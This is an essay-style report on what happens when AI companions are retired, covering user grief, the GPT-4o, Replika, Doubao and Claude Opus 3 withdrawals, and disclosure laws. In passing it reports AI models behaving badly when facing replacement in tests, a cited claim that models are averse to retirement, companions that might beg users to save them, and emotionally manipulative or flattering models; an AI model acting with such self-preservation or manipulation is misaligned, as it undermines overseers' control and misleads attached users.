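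Surveying users only after a loss can give misleading results about whether ignorance made them more vulnerable. Someone whose companion suddenly changes has a strong reason to find out what a model is and how it differs from the stored memories. Even if ignorance had made people more vulnerable at the start, the worst affected might know more than average a month later. A fair test would have to measure users' knowledge objectively before they heard about the change, and their separation distress afterwards. A company about to replace a model could do this easily, since it knows the date.

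Knowledge might help in a more practical way by giving a user some control. Someone who knows that the character depends partly on saved text can keep her own copy of that text. Someone with enough skill can run an openly available model on her own computer, where no company can update it. She may be just as attached as other users, but she is much less likely to lose the companion.

### Not knowing what the company will do

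Replika's users could not have used knowledge of language models to predict the February 2023 change, work out its cause or tell whether the company would reverse it.

Some direct evidence suggests that surprise makes a loss worse. Gahui Kim and colleagues, in *No Time to Say Goodbye* (2026), had 26 people talk to an AI companion that then ended the interaction, either suddenly or after a warning. Those who were warned felt less loss, especially less sadness. The benefit looked larger among people with a stronger one-sided bond with the companion (*d* = −1.55, compared with −0.81 for the others). However, each of those comparisons rests on a handful of participants, and nobody in the experiment was losing a companion of several years.

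Do and colleagues studied real losses, using software to classify about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of their 30 cases. When a disruption began, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% on average. Suicidal expression, loneliness and several other signs of distress rose more when the company had removed something that people relied on for the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation. They found no clear difference in the immediate reaction to properly and poorly announced changes. After poorly announced changes, the odds of a post expressing depression grew by an extra 1.4% a day, though the interval for this estimate includes zero.

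Nineteen cases are too few to rule out a benefit from advance notice. The researchers also used a single date for each case, so they couldn't separate distress at an announcement from distress at the change itself. They counted Soulmate's one week of notice as adequate, but a week may be enough time to save a chat history and still too short to get used to a loss.

Choosing to end the relationship may matter more than being told in advance that it will end. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who ended the relationship themselves were more likely to move on without a long struggle. They knew when and why it would end, and that the ending was final. They may also have been more ready to leave, which would produce the same pattern.

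Not knowing why a companion changed can add to the pain. Many Replika users took it as rejection when their companions suddenly refused them. If they had known the company had changed what the companions would discuss, they could have blamed the company instead. But people who blamed the company often believed the real companion was still there behind the restrictions, and they kept trying to free it. People who thought the companion itself had changed tended to look back on the relationship and accept that it was over. An accurate explanation might therefore spare users the feeling of rejection but make the loss harder to accept, because they still hope to get the companion back.

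Whether that hope is reasonable depends on the company's plans, which users can't know from the outside. Replika restored the old version for the users who waited, but Soulmate's users would have waited for nothing.

A11y Paradise summarises the researcher Anna Hollis's account of a woman named Andrea and her Replika companion, Xander. An update altered Xander's speech, gender and memory, and a reset then preserved only the name. Andrea refused to delete what was left and kept paying for subscriptions she had tried to get refunded. Hollis thinks the company's opaque decisions made Andrea's grief worse.

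### Is the grief mistaken?

Futurism's *404 Boyfriends* describes people on X mocking a woman's farewell to her chatbot boyfriend. One advised her to create an imaginary friend instead, because "it's free".

There is a serious argument behind the mockery of this grief. Grieving for a partner seems to involve believing that someone who cared about you has gone. If the companion never cared about anything, that belief is false, and the user has made a discovery rather than suffered a loss, like someone who learns that a pen friend was a hoax. On this view, understanding the machine should end the grief, and any grief that remains is irrational.

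The opposing view is that people grieve for what was in their own lives, and much of that was real. Theo's user has lost a nightly habit, a source of comfort and a set of jokes nobody else would get. People grieve when a childhood home burns down, even though they don't suppose it loved them. The man who missed his knight seems to have reasoned this way, since he said she was code and his emotions were real. The head priest at the AIBO temple has said that everything has a bit of soul, which would make the question of sentience even less important.

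A defender of the first view could reply that losing a habit and some comfort justifies disappointment but not mourning. Users do seem to distinguish the two. When De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine various losses, they expected to be as disappointed about losing a favourite app as about losing their Replika (75 out of 100 for both). But they expected to mourn the Replika more than any other product on the list, rating it 64, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. These ratings don't show that the mourning is justified. If a user most valued being loved, and her companion did not love her, then she is partly mourning something she never had.

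It seems best to judge each belief in a person's grief separately. A user who says "I miss our evenings" is right about that, but if she also thinks "She is frightened in there without me," she is probably wrong, and she may suffer for the companion as well as for herself. We can't be certain she is wrong, because experts disagree about whether some current systems have experiences. Explaining how the companion works could relieve her fear, though she may still miss the evenings.

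Hearing from strangers that their grief rests on a mistake may leave people worse off, even if the strangers are right. Grief researchers use the term "disenfranchised grief" for grief over losses that other people don't accept as a reason to mourn. "I try not to cry in front of my husband," Andrea said about Xander. People who hide their grief can't get much comfort from others, and some who lose a companion already had few people to turn to.

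## How companies should retire a companion people are attached to

A company that withdraws a companion decides when users find out, how long they can keep using it after that, and what they can take with them. It can make these decisions well without settling whether users' grief is rational. The best-documented withdrawal is OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, which took two attempts.

### OpenAI's two retirements of GPT-4o

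OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. In the launch demonstration, staff asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

Thousands of users protested within hours of OpenAI withdrawing GPT-4o, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

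In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that when a conversation turned to a sensitive or emotional topic, the system could switch to a different model from the one the user had picked. Subscribers who paid to keep GPT-4o for comfort could therefore lose it when they were upset.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. It said that users had missed the model's warmth and its help with creative work, that newer models now offered both, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It added that retiring old models would let it focus on the ones most people use.

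The 0.1% figure makes the group look smaller than it was. Only paid subscribers could choose older models (Thurrott, *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*, 2026). If, hypothetically, one user in 20 were a subscriber, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. And for every 100 million people using ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% is 100,000 people.

Users kept their old conversations, but newer models now wrote the replies. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and university customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, 49 days longer than everyone else. GPT-4o also stayed in the API, the paid connection that lets other software use a model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people were making replacements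 before the deadline. But on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available dates from November 2024, so anyone who rebuilt a companion on it would get an older model than the one they had been talking to.

### What the protesters asked for

Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts published under the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

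Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as the rest to make claims about users' rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%). Of the 31 posts with words such as "forced", 52% made such claims. Lai found no significant link between mentioning a loss of choice and using language of grief or friendship, and concludes that the way OpenAI imposed the change helped turn private loss into a collective protest. This is plausible, but the two measures overlap in meaning, because someone who complains of being forced is close to demanding a choice. A week of posts under a protest hashtag also can't show how many of GPT-4o's users were attached to it.

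Wu collected many more posts, 61,846 from 6,270 accounts, over the eight months to March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini to classify them. About 27,560 made a specific demand, and some made several:

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop altering the model's behaviour, for example by switching models | 21% |
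| More control over which model to use | 20% |
| Fair notice, time to move or an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Long-term preservation, or a copy users can run themselves | 4% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1% |

Wu has not yet checked these classifications of demands against those of human readers, so the exact shares may change. Still, the protesters asked for an explanation about as often as they asked for the model. Only the company could give that explanation, however much the protesters knew about language models.

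### China's withdrawals of July 2026

Chinese regulators' rules on humanlike AI, issued in April 2026, took effect on 15 July. That day, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen withdrew their companion features, including characters users had built. Sixth Tone reports that Qwen's features shut down immediately, while Doubao gave users until 15 October to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before deleting them.

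The companies had about three months to prepare, but users seem to have had much less. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"), a 2026 Chinese feature from 凤凰网, describes a graduate student who found the notice on 3 July, 12 days before her companion was retired. She had talked to him for 673 days, but she couldn't transfer any of the chats because someone else had created the character. She tried to rebuild him by hand in another app, where he rambled.

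A restaurant owner in the same feature knew the shutdown date but had been too busy to think about it. In their last exchange, she told her companion to wait for her to come home, and the app replied that he had been deleted. Another woman missed the news because a relative had just died. She opened the app three days after the shutdown, wanting to talk about the death.

The official transfer process had no bulk export, so users had to select messages one by one. One woman paid to extract 35,000 messages and rebuilt her companion on another system within days. The new version had lost its sense of time and no longer seemed to have a life of its own, but she was happy to have him back. Three days before the shutdown, Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, released a free tool for exporting chats. Since a student could do this, cost probably didn't stop the platforms from offering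 a similar tool.

Consumer sites had received nearly 1,000 complaints by mid-August, and the platforms had not responded publicly. Many users insisted they were not emotionally dependent on their companions and were only defending their digital intellectual property. 凤凰网 describes this argument as a way to win wider support, but it also reflected shame about the relationships.

### Moxie, a robot that needed its maker

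Moxie was a robot that talked with children to help them practise social and emotional skills. Its US maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through. The robot relied on the company's servers, so the machines that families had bought for about $800 would no longer be able to hold a conversation. Embodied could not say exactly when this would happen, but it gave parents a letter to help them explain the loss to their children.

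OpenMoxie, free software that lets owners run a replacement server at home, later got some Moxie robots working again. That was a better outcome than most closures allow, but it depended on people doing extra work for a failed company and on parents who could set up a server.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone furthest in stating a policy. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the adjustable numbers that training produces, so Anthropic could bring a retired model back. The company also promises to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model states, but it doesn't commit to acting on them.

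Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API. Its interview answers included a wish to keep sharing its "musings", so Anthropic gave it a blog with weekly essays for at least three months. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no similar promise for other models. According to Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were due to leave the API on that date, after which requests to them would fail.

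In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises API customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. Notice ranged from 60 to 189 days for the retirements it announced between June 2025 and February 2026. The page also lists an earliest possible retirement date for each current model. But it is written for software developers, and someone who only chats with Claude is unlikely to read it.

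Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* suggests that users try newer models early, switch on memory, and ask Claude to turn favourite conversations into instructions for its successor. It also tells users that the company has deprecated most models about a year after release, which is useful to know before becoming attached to one.

The table compares these cases with the earlier withdrawals of Replika's role-play and of Soulmate.

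| Withdrawal | Warning | What users could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play, February 2023 | None | The changed companion; long-standing users could return to the old version seven weeks later |
| Soulmate, 2023 | About a week | Whatever they copied themselves |
| Moxie, December 2024 | No exact date | The robot, and later software to run it at home |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | Their chats; the model returned within days for subscribers |
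| Claude Opus 3, January 2026 | 189 days, for developers | The model itself, for subscribers |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Their chats, with replies from newer models |
| Doubao and Qwen companions, July 2026 | 12 days for one user | On Doubao, characters and selected messages moved to another app |

Companies gave the longest notice to business customers, whose software breaks when a model disappears. People who had organized their evenings around a companion got about two weeks' notice at most, and some got none.

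### Duties to users and duties to models

Anthropic gives four reasons for its commitments. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to study old ones. In tests using fictional scenarios, some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, so gentler retirements might make models safer. The most speculative reason is that the models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

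A company owes users honest notice and a fair chance to save what they wrote, even if the companion feels nothing. Its duties to the model, if it has any, depend mostly on whether the model has interests of its own. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement, and that retiring them is disrespectful. The evidence is largely models' own answers to questions. Anthropic cautions that the context of the interview can bias such answers. Training on human writing would also lead a model to express fear of death whether or not it felt any.

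Duties to users and duties to the model call for different measures. Storing a model's weights doesn't help a user who can't talk to it. It isn't clear that storage helps the model much either, and *Model weight preservation* calls the policy a good precedent but doubtful as a direct intervention. Exporting a user's memories to a new model helps the user but not the old model. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* praises Anthropic's commitments as beyond anything other AI labs had done, but argues that the company still needs practical ways to keep old models accessible, which would help users directly.

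A company's duties to a retired model and to its users can conflict. Giving the model a blog may be a courtesy to it, but the blog also invites attached users to see a person behind the model. The Decoder made that complaint in its headline *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. But if a model does have preferences, hiding them to keep users calm would be wrong. The best compromise is probably to publish the model's retirement interview along with an explanation of how much its answers depend on the questions, so that a grieving user doesn't take one polished reply as a last wish.

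### Early notice

Advance notice of a retirement closes the part of the knowledge gap that concerns the company's plans. It costs a financially healthy company little, mainly the expense of running the old model for a few more weeks and the lost revenue from subscribers who leave early. A failing start-up has a harder choice, because announcing that it may close could scare off the investor who would have saved it.

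There is little evidence that advance notice reduces grief. Notice helped in Kim and colleagues' small experiment, but Do and colleagues found no clear difference in people's immediate reactions to real withdrawals. Notice can also intensify the bond for a while. The woman who exported 35,000 messages spent much of her last fortnight with her companion on an imaginary world tour. Separation distress in Kirk and colleagues' trial also rose most in the final week.

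People need time to save their chats and arrange other support. When there is no emergency, 60 days' notice seems a reasonable minimum, since Anthropic already gives businesses that much. The notice should appear inside the conversation more than once, so that someone who is busy with a funeral, for example, doesn't miss it.

A warning at the end comes after users have become attached. Companies could also show new users the earliest date the companion might change, as Anthropic does for developers. Someone who learns on the first evening that a companion is guaranteed only until February can consider that before she relies on it.

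### Exporting memories and instructions

An export should include the full chat history, the stored memories and the instructions that define the character, in a format that other software can read. The export also shows users something about how the companion worked. A woman who opens the file and finds a page of instructions and 200 short notes about her life can see what the company had been giving the model before each reply. She can also see that the file doesn't include the model itself, which used those notes to write the replies.

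Exporting a companion takes little technical work, but companies may regard their hidden instructions as trade secrets. Characters can also belong to someone else. Several of the Chinese companions came from a video game, and the one with 35,000 messages copied a real former boyfriend's appearance and voice. He has a claim to privacy that a company could overlook if it exported companions in bulk.

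Export could prolong attachment by making it easy to keep rebuilding a companion, with disappointing results each time. It could also prolong an already confusing relationship. The copy of the former boyfriend revived the woman's feelings for the real man, and she bought him two presents. But she had already paid to export everything. Withholding an official export mostly hurts people with less money or skill, and a company can offer the file without encouraging anyone to rebuild the companion.

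### Continued access

Keeping the old model online spares users the loss, at least for now. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment on imagined updates, people mourned less for a companion that had turned cold if they could go back to the old one. But keeping the old model doesn't close the knowledge gap by itself, because users still know no more about their companion's future unless the company also gives an end date.

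Anthropic says the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to the number it keeps available. Each model needs computing power on standby, however few people use it. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping a model online costs $200,000 a month. That is $2 per user with 100,000 users and $200 per user with 1,000. The last and most attached users are therefore the most expensive to serve.

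Charging attached users the full cost of keeping the old model running may be fair, but it gives the company income from the people who find it hardest to leave. Continued access also gives their attachment more time to grow. A company that offers it should close the old model to new users, state the price and end date in advance, and not use the companion to sell the subscription.

### Releasing the weights or the server software

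A company can go further and give users the means to run the companion themselves, so that they no longer depend on the company's plans. For a robot such as Moxie, this mostly means releasing the server software. For a chatbot, the company would have to publish the model's weights, which would also let outside researchers examine the model.

If a company publicly releases the model behind a retired companion, most users would still depend on another company to host it, because few people own a computer that could run a large model. The drawbacks are greater for the original company, which would give competitors a product it spent heavily to build. Others could remove the safeguards, and no one could withdraw the model if it turned out to encourage delusions. Users could also keep their bond with the companion indefinitely, which would benefit some of them but keep others in a relationship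 they would be better off leaving.

Releasing a model publicly makes the most sense when a small company closes and the model is no more dangerous than those already freely available. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights lasts only as long as the company does, so a similar promise from Moxie's maker would have ended just when the robot's owners needed it. A maker of companion robots could give its server software to an independent custodian from the start and instruct the custodian to release it if the company fails. Businesses already make similar arrangements for software they rely on.

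### Staged endings

A #Keep4o user wrote to a companion called Hugh, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." A staged ending gives users that chance, and lets them know when the relationship will end and that the ending is final. The company might first close the companion to new users, then stop it from starting conversations or selling upgrades, then offer a last conversation on a known date, and finally end its replies but let users read their old chats.

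Giving users a chance to say goodbye takes some staff time and means a few weeks of lost sales. The danger is that a model trained on human farewells may tell users that it is frightened or beg them to save it, which would strengthen their belief in its mind just before it is shut down. The company should test these conversations beforehand and have the companion describe the shutdown accurately. A eulogy written by the model for a product launch, as OpenAI arranged for GPT-4o, has the drawbacks of a farewell but doesn't let users say goodbye.

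Nobody should have to attend the ending, since more than half of the people in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial left without saying goodbye.

### Support for vulnerable users

Some people will need more than a file and a shutdown date. Chen Yu, a researcher at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that users can recover only once others acknowledge their grief. A company can cheaply provide some of that acknowledgment by saying plainly that people may grieve and by giving them somewhere to talk to one another. When users are children, the company should tell their parents first.

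The users at greatest risk from losing a companion are hard to identify. The company could look for those who talk to it for hours a day or mention suicide, but this means searching intimate conversations, and users may not know that the company can do this. Asking everyone whether they want help is less intrusive, though it will miss some of the people at risk. Trained staff are expensive, and a bankrupt company can't pay them, so it would have to set the money aside earlier.

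Another chatbot is the cheapest form of support and also the most likely to deepen attachment. A company that comforts grieving users by introducing a replacement companion is selling to them. Support does less than any of the other measures to close the knowledge gap, unless the person giving it also explains what happened and why. No study has compared these measures, so any ranking of them rests on judgement.

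### When a model should go quickly

Long notice is a mistake if the model is harming people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o overly flattering, and keeping it available for another 60 days would not have helped anyone. That case was easy because users could return to the familiar previous version. The decision is harder when people love the trait that worries the company. OpenAI said one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o was less "unhealthy" emotional reliance, while the protesters were asking for GPT-4o's warmth.

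*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. In the extreme case, the most manipulative companion would be the hardest to withdraw because it would have the most loyal defenders. A company therefore shouldn't let the size of a protest decide whether it retires a companion. But a protest isn't evidence that the companion was harmful, either. People also protest when they lose things that are good for them, and many of GPT-4o's defenders had lost a tool they used for work.

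The length of notice should depend on whether each extra day would prevent more distress than the model would cause by running for another day. If a companion encourages users to hurt themselves, the company may need to switch it off immediately. If it is only a little too agreeable, a few weeks' notice probably does more good than harm, and the company can use that time to stop new sign-ups and move the people at greatest risk to another model first. It should tell users when it moves them, unlike a system that changes models mid-conversation without notice.

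An emergency justifies short notice, but not deleting anyone's chats or hiding the reason. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, it cited low usage and better replacements and did not mention emotional reliance. Nearly three months earlier, a member of its technical staff had posted that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model" and that he hoped it would die soon. If safety was part of the decision, users deserved to hear that from OpenAI, because some were about to rebuild the same companion elsewhere. If it wasn't, there was no emergency, and OpenAI could have given them the same 64 days' notice as its business customers.

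## What disclosure laws require and whether they close the gap

OpenAI voluntarily gave GPT-4o's users 15 days' warning of the model's final retirement. New York and California already had laws on companion AI in force, but neither law requires a company to tell users that it is discontinuing a companion. Both mainly require companies to disclose that users are talking to an AI, which many attached users already know.

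### New York and California

New York's law took effect first, on 5 November 2025. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (New York State Legislature, 2025) requires companies to tell users, aloud or in writing, that they are "not communicating with a human". Companies must give this notice at the start of a conversation, but no more than once a day is required, and repeat it at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The section makes no exception for users who already know they are not talking to a human.

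New York's notice has to tell users only that the companion is not human, though some accounts overstate the requirement. *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) quotes a researcher who says that companies must also tell users the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but those words are not in the enacted section.

New York's law applies to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions unprompted and keep up a dialogue about the user's personal life. But its definitions, in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, exclude systems designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency. The maker of a general-purpose assistant could therefore argue that the law doesn't cover its product, even when someone talks to it every night about her divorce.

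The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first companion law, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires companies to notify adults that a companion is an AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

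California has since rewritten its rules for minors with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and that OpenAI supported it. From 1 July 2027, companies must repeat the AI notice periodically in long conversations with anyone under 18, in language a child can understand. The law also goes well beyond disclosure by limiting how companions may behave towards children.

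The change may leave California with no statute requiring reminders for minors in the first half of 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes the old three-hour reminder but sets no separate date for the deletion, and new Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January. Companies may well keep the reminders running anyway.

### Europe and China

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction. The EU postponed some other parts of the Act, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that this duty took effect on schedule. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, official guidelines list AI companions and robotic pets among the systems covered.

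Under the Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the duty does not apply when it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, argue that this could exempt the cases that matter most. A man who designs his own companion on Character.AI, choosing her name and temperament, almost certainly knows she is artificial, so he may never receive a notice even though he is a likely candidate for attachment.

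The guidelines partly address this. McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations* notes that the draft suggested periodic reminders where users may form emotional attachments. The final version came out on 20 July 2026, and TrustArc describes it as largely consistent with the draft, with special consideration for children and vulnerable people. But the guidelines aren't binding, and reminding users that they are talking to an AI, when that is already obvious, is still only identity disclosure.

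China's interim measures on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026, the day Doubao and Qwen withdrew their companion features. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft went further than the American and European notice rules. It required companies to tell users prominently that they were talking to an AI, repeat this in pop-up messages to anyone who seemed overly dependent, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. It also barred them from making dependence a design goal or obstructing users who wanted to leave, and required measures such as advance notice when a company withdrew a feature. The final measures may differ from the draft in detail.

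The draft set no minimum period for that notice, so the duty to give it may not guarantee users much warning. One user of the Chinese companions found out 12 days before they were withdrawn.

### Other states and Congress

Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science counted about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July. Its *AI Chatbots* (2026) finds that most of them share the same basic provisions: regular notices that the chatbot isn't human, a procedure for users in crisis, limits on posing as a licensed professional, and stricter rules for minors. Several states modelled their proposals on California's SB 243.

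Frei and Sparzynski describe a Utah law that requires mental health chatbots to answer truthfully when users ask what they are. They also describe a North Carolina bill, SB624, that would come closest to disclosing how companion AI works. Companies would have to explain in plain language that a companion is a statistical model designed to mimic conversation, and that it isn't sentient and has no emotions such as love and no preferences of its own. Users would have to confirm that they understood this.

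Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August 2026, though the KIDS Act had passed the House. That bill would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to suggest breaks to minors after three hours. The GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions and forbid any chatbot from claiming to be human. A Senate committee had approved a version of it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The SAFE BOTs Act would commission a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, but it would not fund any new disclosure about how chatbots work. It would also block states from passing laws on the same subjects.

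### Which parts of the knowledge gap the laws cover

A 30-year-old woman who already knows that her companion is software would learn nothing new from a notice that it is an AI. If she talked to it for 40 minutes every evening, she would get that notice at least 365 times a year in New York. In Los Angeles, the company would never have to show it to her. In Paris, she would get it once, or not at all if the company could show that it was obvious she was talking to an AI. Her conversations would be too short to trigger the three-hour reminder anywhere.

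The table shows which of the three parts of the knowledge gap each main law or bill addresses. The entries for the two federal bills follow JCOTS's summaries.

| Law or bill | Identity | Mechanism | Purpose | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, in force November 2025 | Daily, and every three hours | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| California SB 243, in force January 2026 | If a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for known minors | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
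| EU AI Act, Article 50, in force August 2026 | By the first interaction, unless obvious | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| China, draft of December 2025 | Prominent notice, with pop-ups for dependent users | Nothing | No disclosure, but dependence can't be a design goal | Advance notice of withdrawals |
| California SB 1119, main duties from July 2027 | Periodic, for children | No explanation, but no claims of feelings to children | A public child safety policy, without engagement goals | A risk assessment before major updates, but no notice to users |
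| North Carolina SB624, proposed | Yes | A statistical model without emotions | Nothing in the notice | Nothing in the notice |
| KIDS Act, passed by the House | Yes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| GUARD Act, in the Senate | Yes, and no claims to be human | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Most of these rules require companies to disclose that the companion is an AI, and little else. Of the laws and bills in the table, only the North Carolina bill would require companies to explain the mechanism, which a curious user could learn about without their help. None would make a company tell users whether it judges its companion by minutes of use or by users' wellbeing. Only the Chinese draft covers disclosure of the companies' plans, which users have no other way of learning.

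### Enforcement so far

The New York attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports that users can't sue and that any fines go to a suicide prevention fund. In California, a person injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But an adult who became attached without being misled can't sue over a missing notice, because none was required.

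The lawsuits that JCOTS describes rest on other grounds. In January 2026, Kentucky accused Character.AI of using deceptive and addictive design to hook minors. Pennsylvania sued the company in May over a chatbot that presented itself as a psychiatrist. Florida sued OpenAI in June, claiming that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's medical expertise. These suits concern what companies promised and how they designed their products, so older laws on consumer protection and medical licensing may do more about the purpose part of the gap than the new notice laws, though only after someone has been harmed.

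JCOTS also warns that attorneys general are often short of staff. An investigator can at least prove that a notice is missing just by opening the app, but proving that a company designed a companion to create dependence would require internal documents.

### Could reminders fail or do harm?

In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University challenged the reminder laws. They based their argument on other people's research and did not test reminders themselves.

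Disclosure laws seem to assume that reminding people that a companion isn't human will make them less attached. But several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway. Similarly, *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) reports that users interviewed by researchers at the institute Data & Society were generally not confused about what they were talking to. They turned to chatbots when they were alone and upset, to voice shame or grief that they felt unable to share elsewhere.

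A reminder could still work on someone who already knows they are talking to an AI, by bringing that fact to mind during a conversation that feels real. Ibrahim and colleagues tested something fairly close to this in their experiment on warning labels, and the plain AI label had no detectable effect. However, the participants were talking to the chatbot for the first time, so they had no long-standing bond for the label to interrupt.

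Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminders could strengthen attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them, tease them or tell their colleagues. Reminding users that it isn't a person may therefore reassure them that their secrets are safe and lead them to share more, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them.

Both steps are plausible, but the argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that users already know what they are being reminded of. If they do, a reminder could encourage them to confide only by making a known fact more prominent, which might also make them more sceptical. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. The reassurance may also be false, since Higley notes that companion apps lack the legal confidentiality that covers a therapist. A notice that added "and the company may store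 what you type" would correct that impression and might make people confide less.

The most serious objection is that reminders could hurt people who are already isolated. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo point to research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which a chatbot comforts users, but knowing that it is artificial saddens them. UW-Milwaukee quotes Laestadius as saying that a reminder may leave such a person "feeling even more alone". She and Campos-Castillo also fear that reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts by suggesting to a desperate user that she can't reach her companion in this world. They cite the last message of one young person who died.

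That evidence can't show that a reminder caused harm or would have caused it. But it would be hard to rule out such a rare harm with ordinary experiments. Suppose that a reminder triggered a crisis in one user out of 10,000. If a trial showed reminders to 2,600 people, there would be about a 77% chance that none of them had a crisis as a result, while showing reminders to a company's ten million users would cause about a thousand crises. Only the companies have enough data to look for such an effect, and they would need to do it with outside supervision.

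Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on how to word reminders and when they should appear or pause, without asking legislators to abandon them. They suspect that reminders do the most harm when a lonely user is talking about her loneliness. Oduro, by contrast, wants disclosures specifically during emotionally heavy exchanges, and Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Each side has a reason, because the companion is most persuasive in these conversations and the user is most fragile. New York avoids this choice by requiring reminders every three hours, whatever the conversation is about.

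### The case for telling people anyway

The case for reminders is strongest for children, since the explanations in the Amsterdam experiments were evidently new to many of them. But those explanations said that the robot had no thoughts or feelings, while SB 1119 requires companies only to tell children that they are talking to an AI. The law also covers everyone under 18, and a 17-year-old who has written essays with ChatGPT would learn as little from the notice as their parents would.

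Some adults are confused too, as some of ELIZA's first users were, and current chatbots are far more convincing. California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled, so a company owes none to a user with dementia who takes the companion for her grandson, as long as most people would see that it is an app. New York's rule has no such condition, so it covers her. Her case is a good argument for giving the notice to everyone, since it takes only a moment of other users' attention.

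Reminders do less for people with delusions about AI. According to JCOTS, the *New York Times* documented over 50 psychological crises associated with chatbot use within about a year. Someone who believes that a chatbot is a newly awakened digital mind already thinks it isn't human, so reading "you are not communicating with a human" every three hours doesn't contradict the delusion.

Another argument for disclosure doesn't depend on its effects. A company that lets a user think she is talking to a person wrongs her, even if the belief makes her happy and she never finds out. She may have chosen to give her time and secrets to a human, and the company has taken that choice away. On this view, an experiment showing that notices don't reduce attachment would be no reason to repeal the laws that require them.

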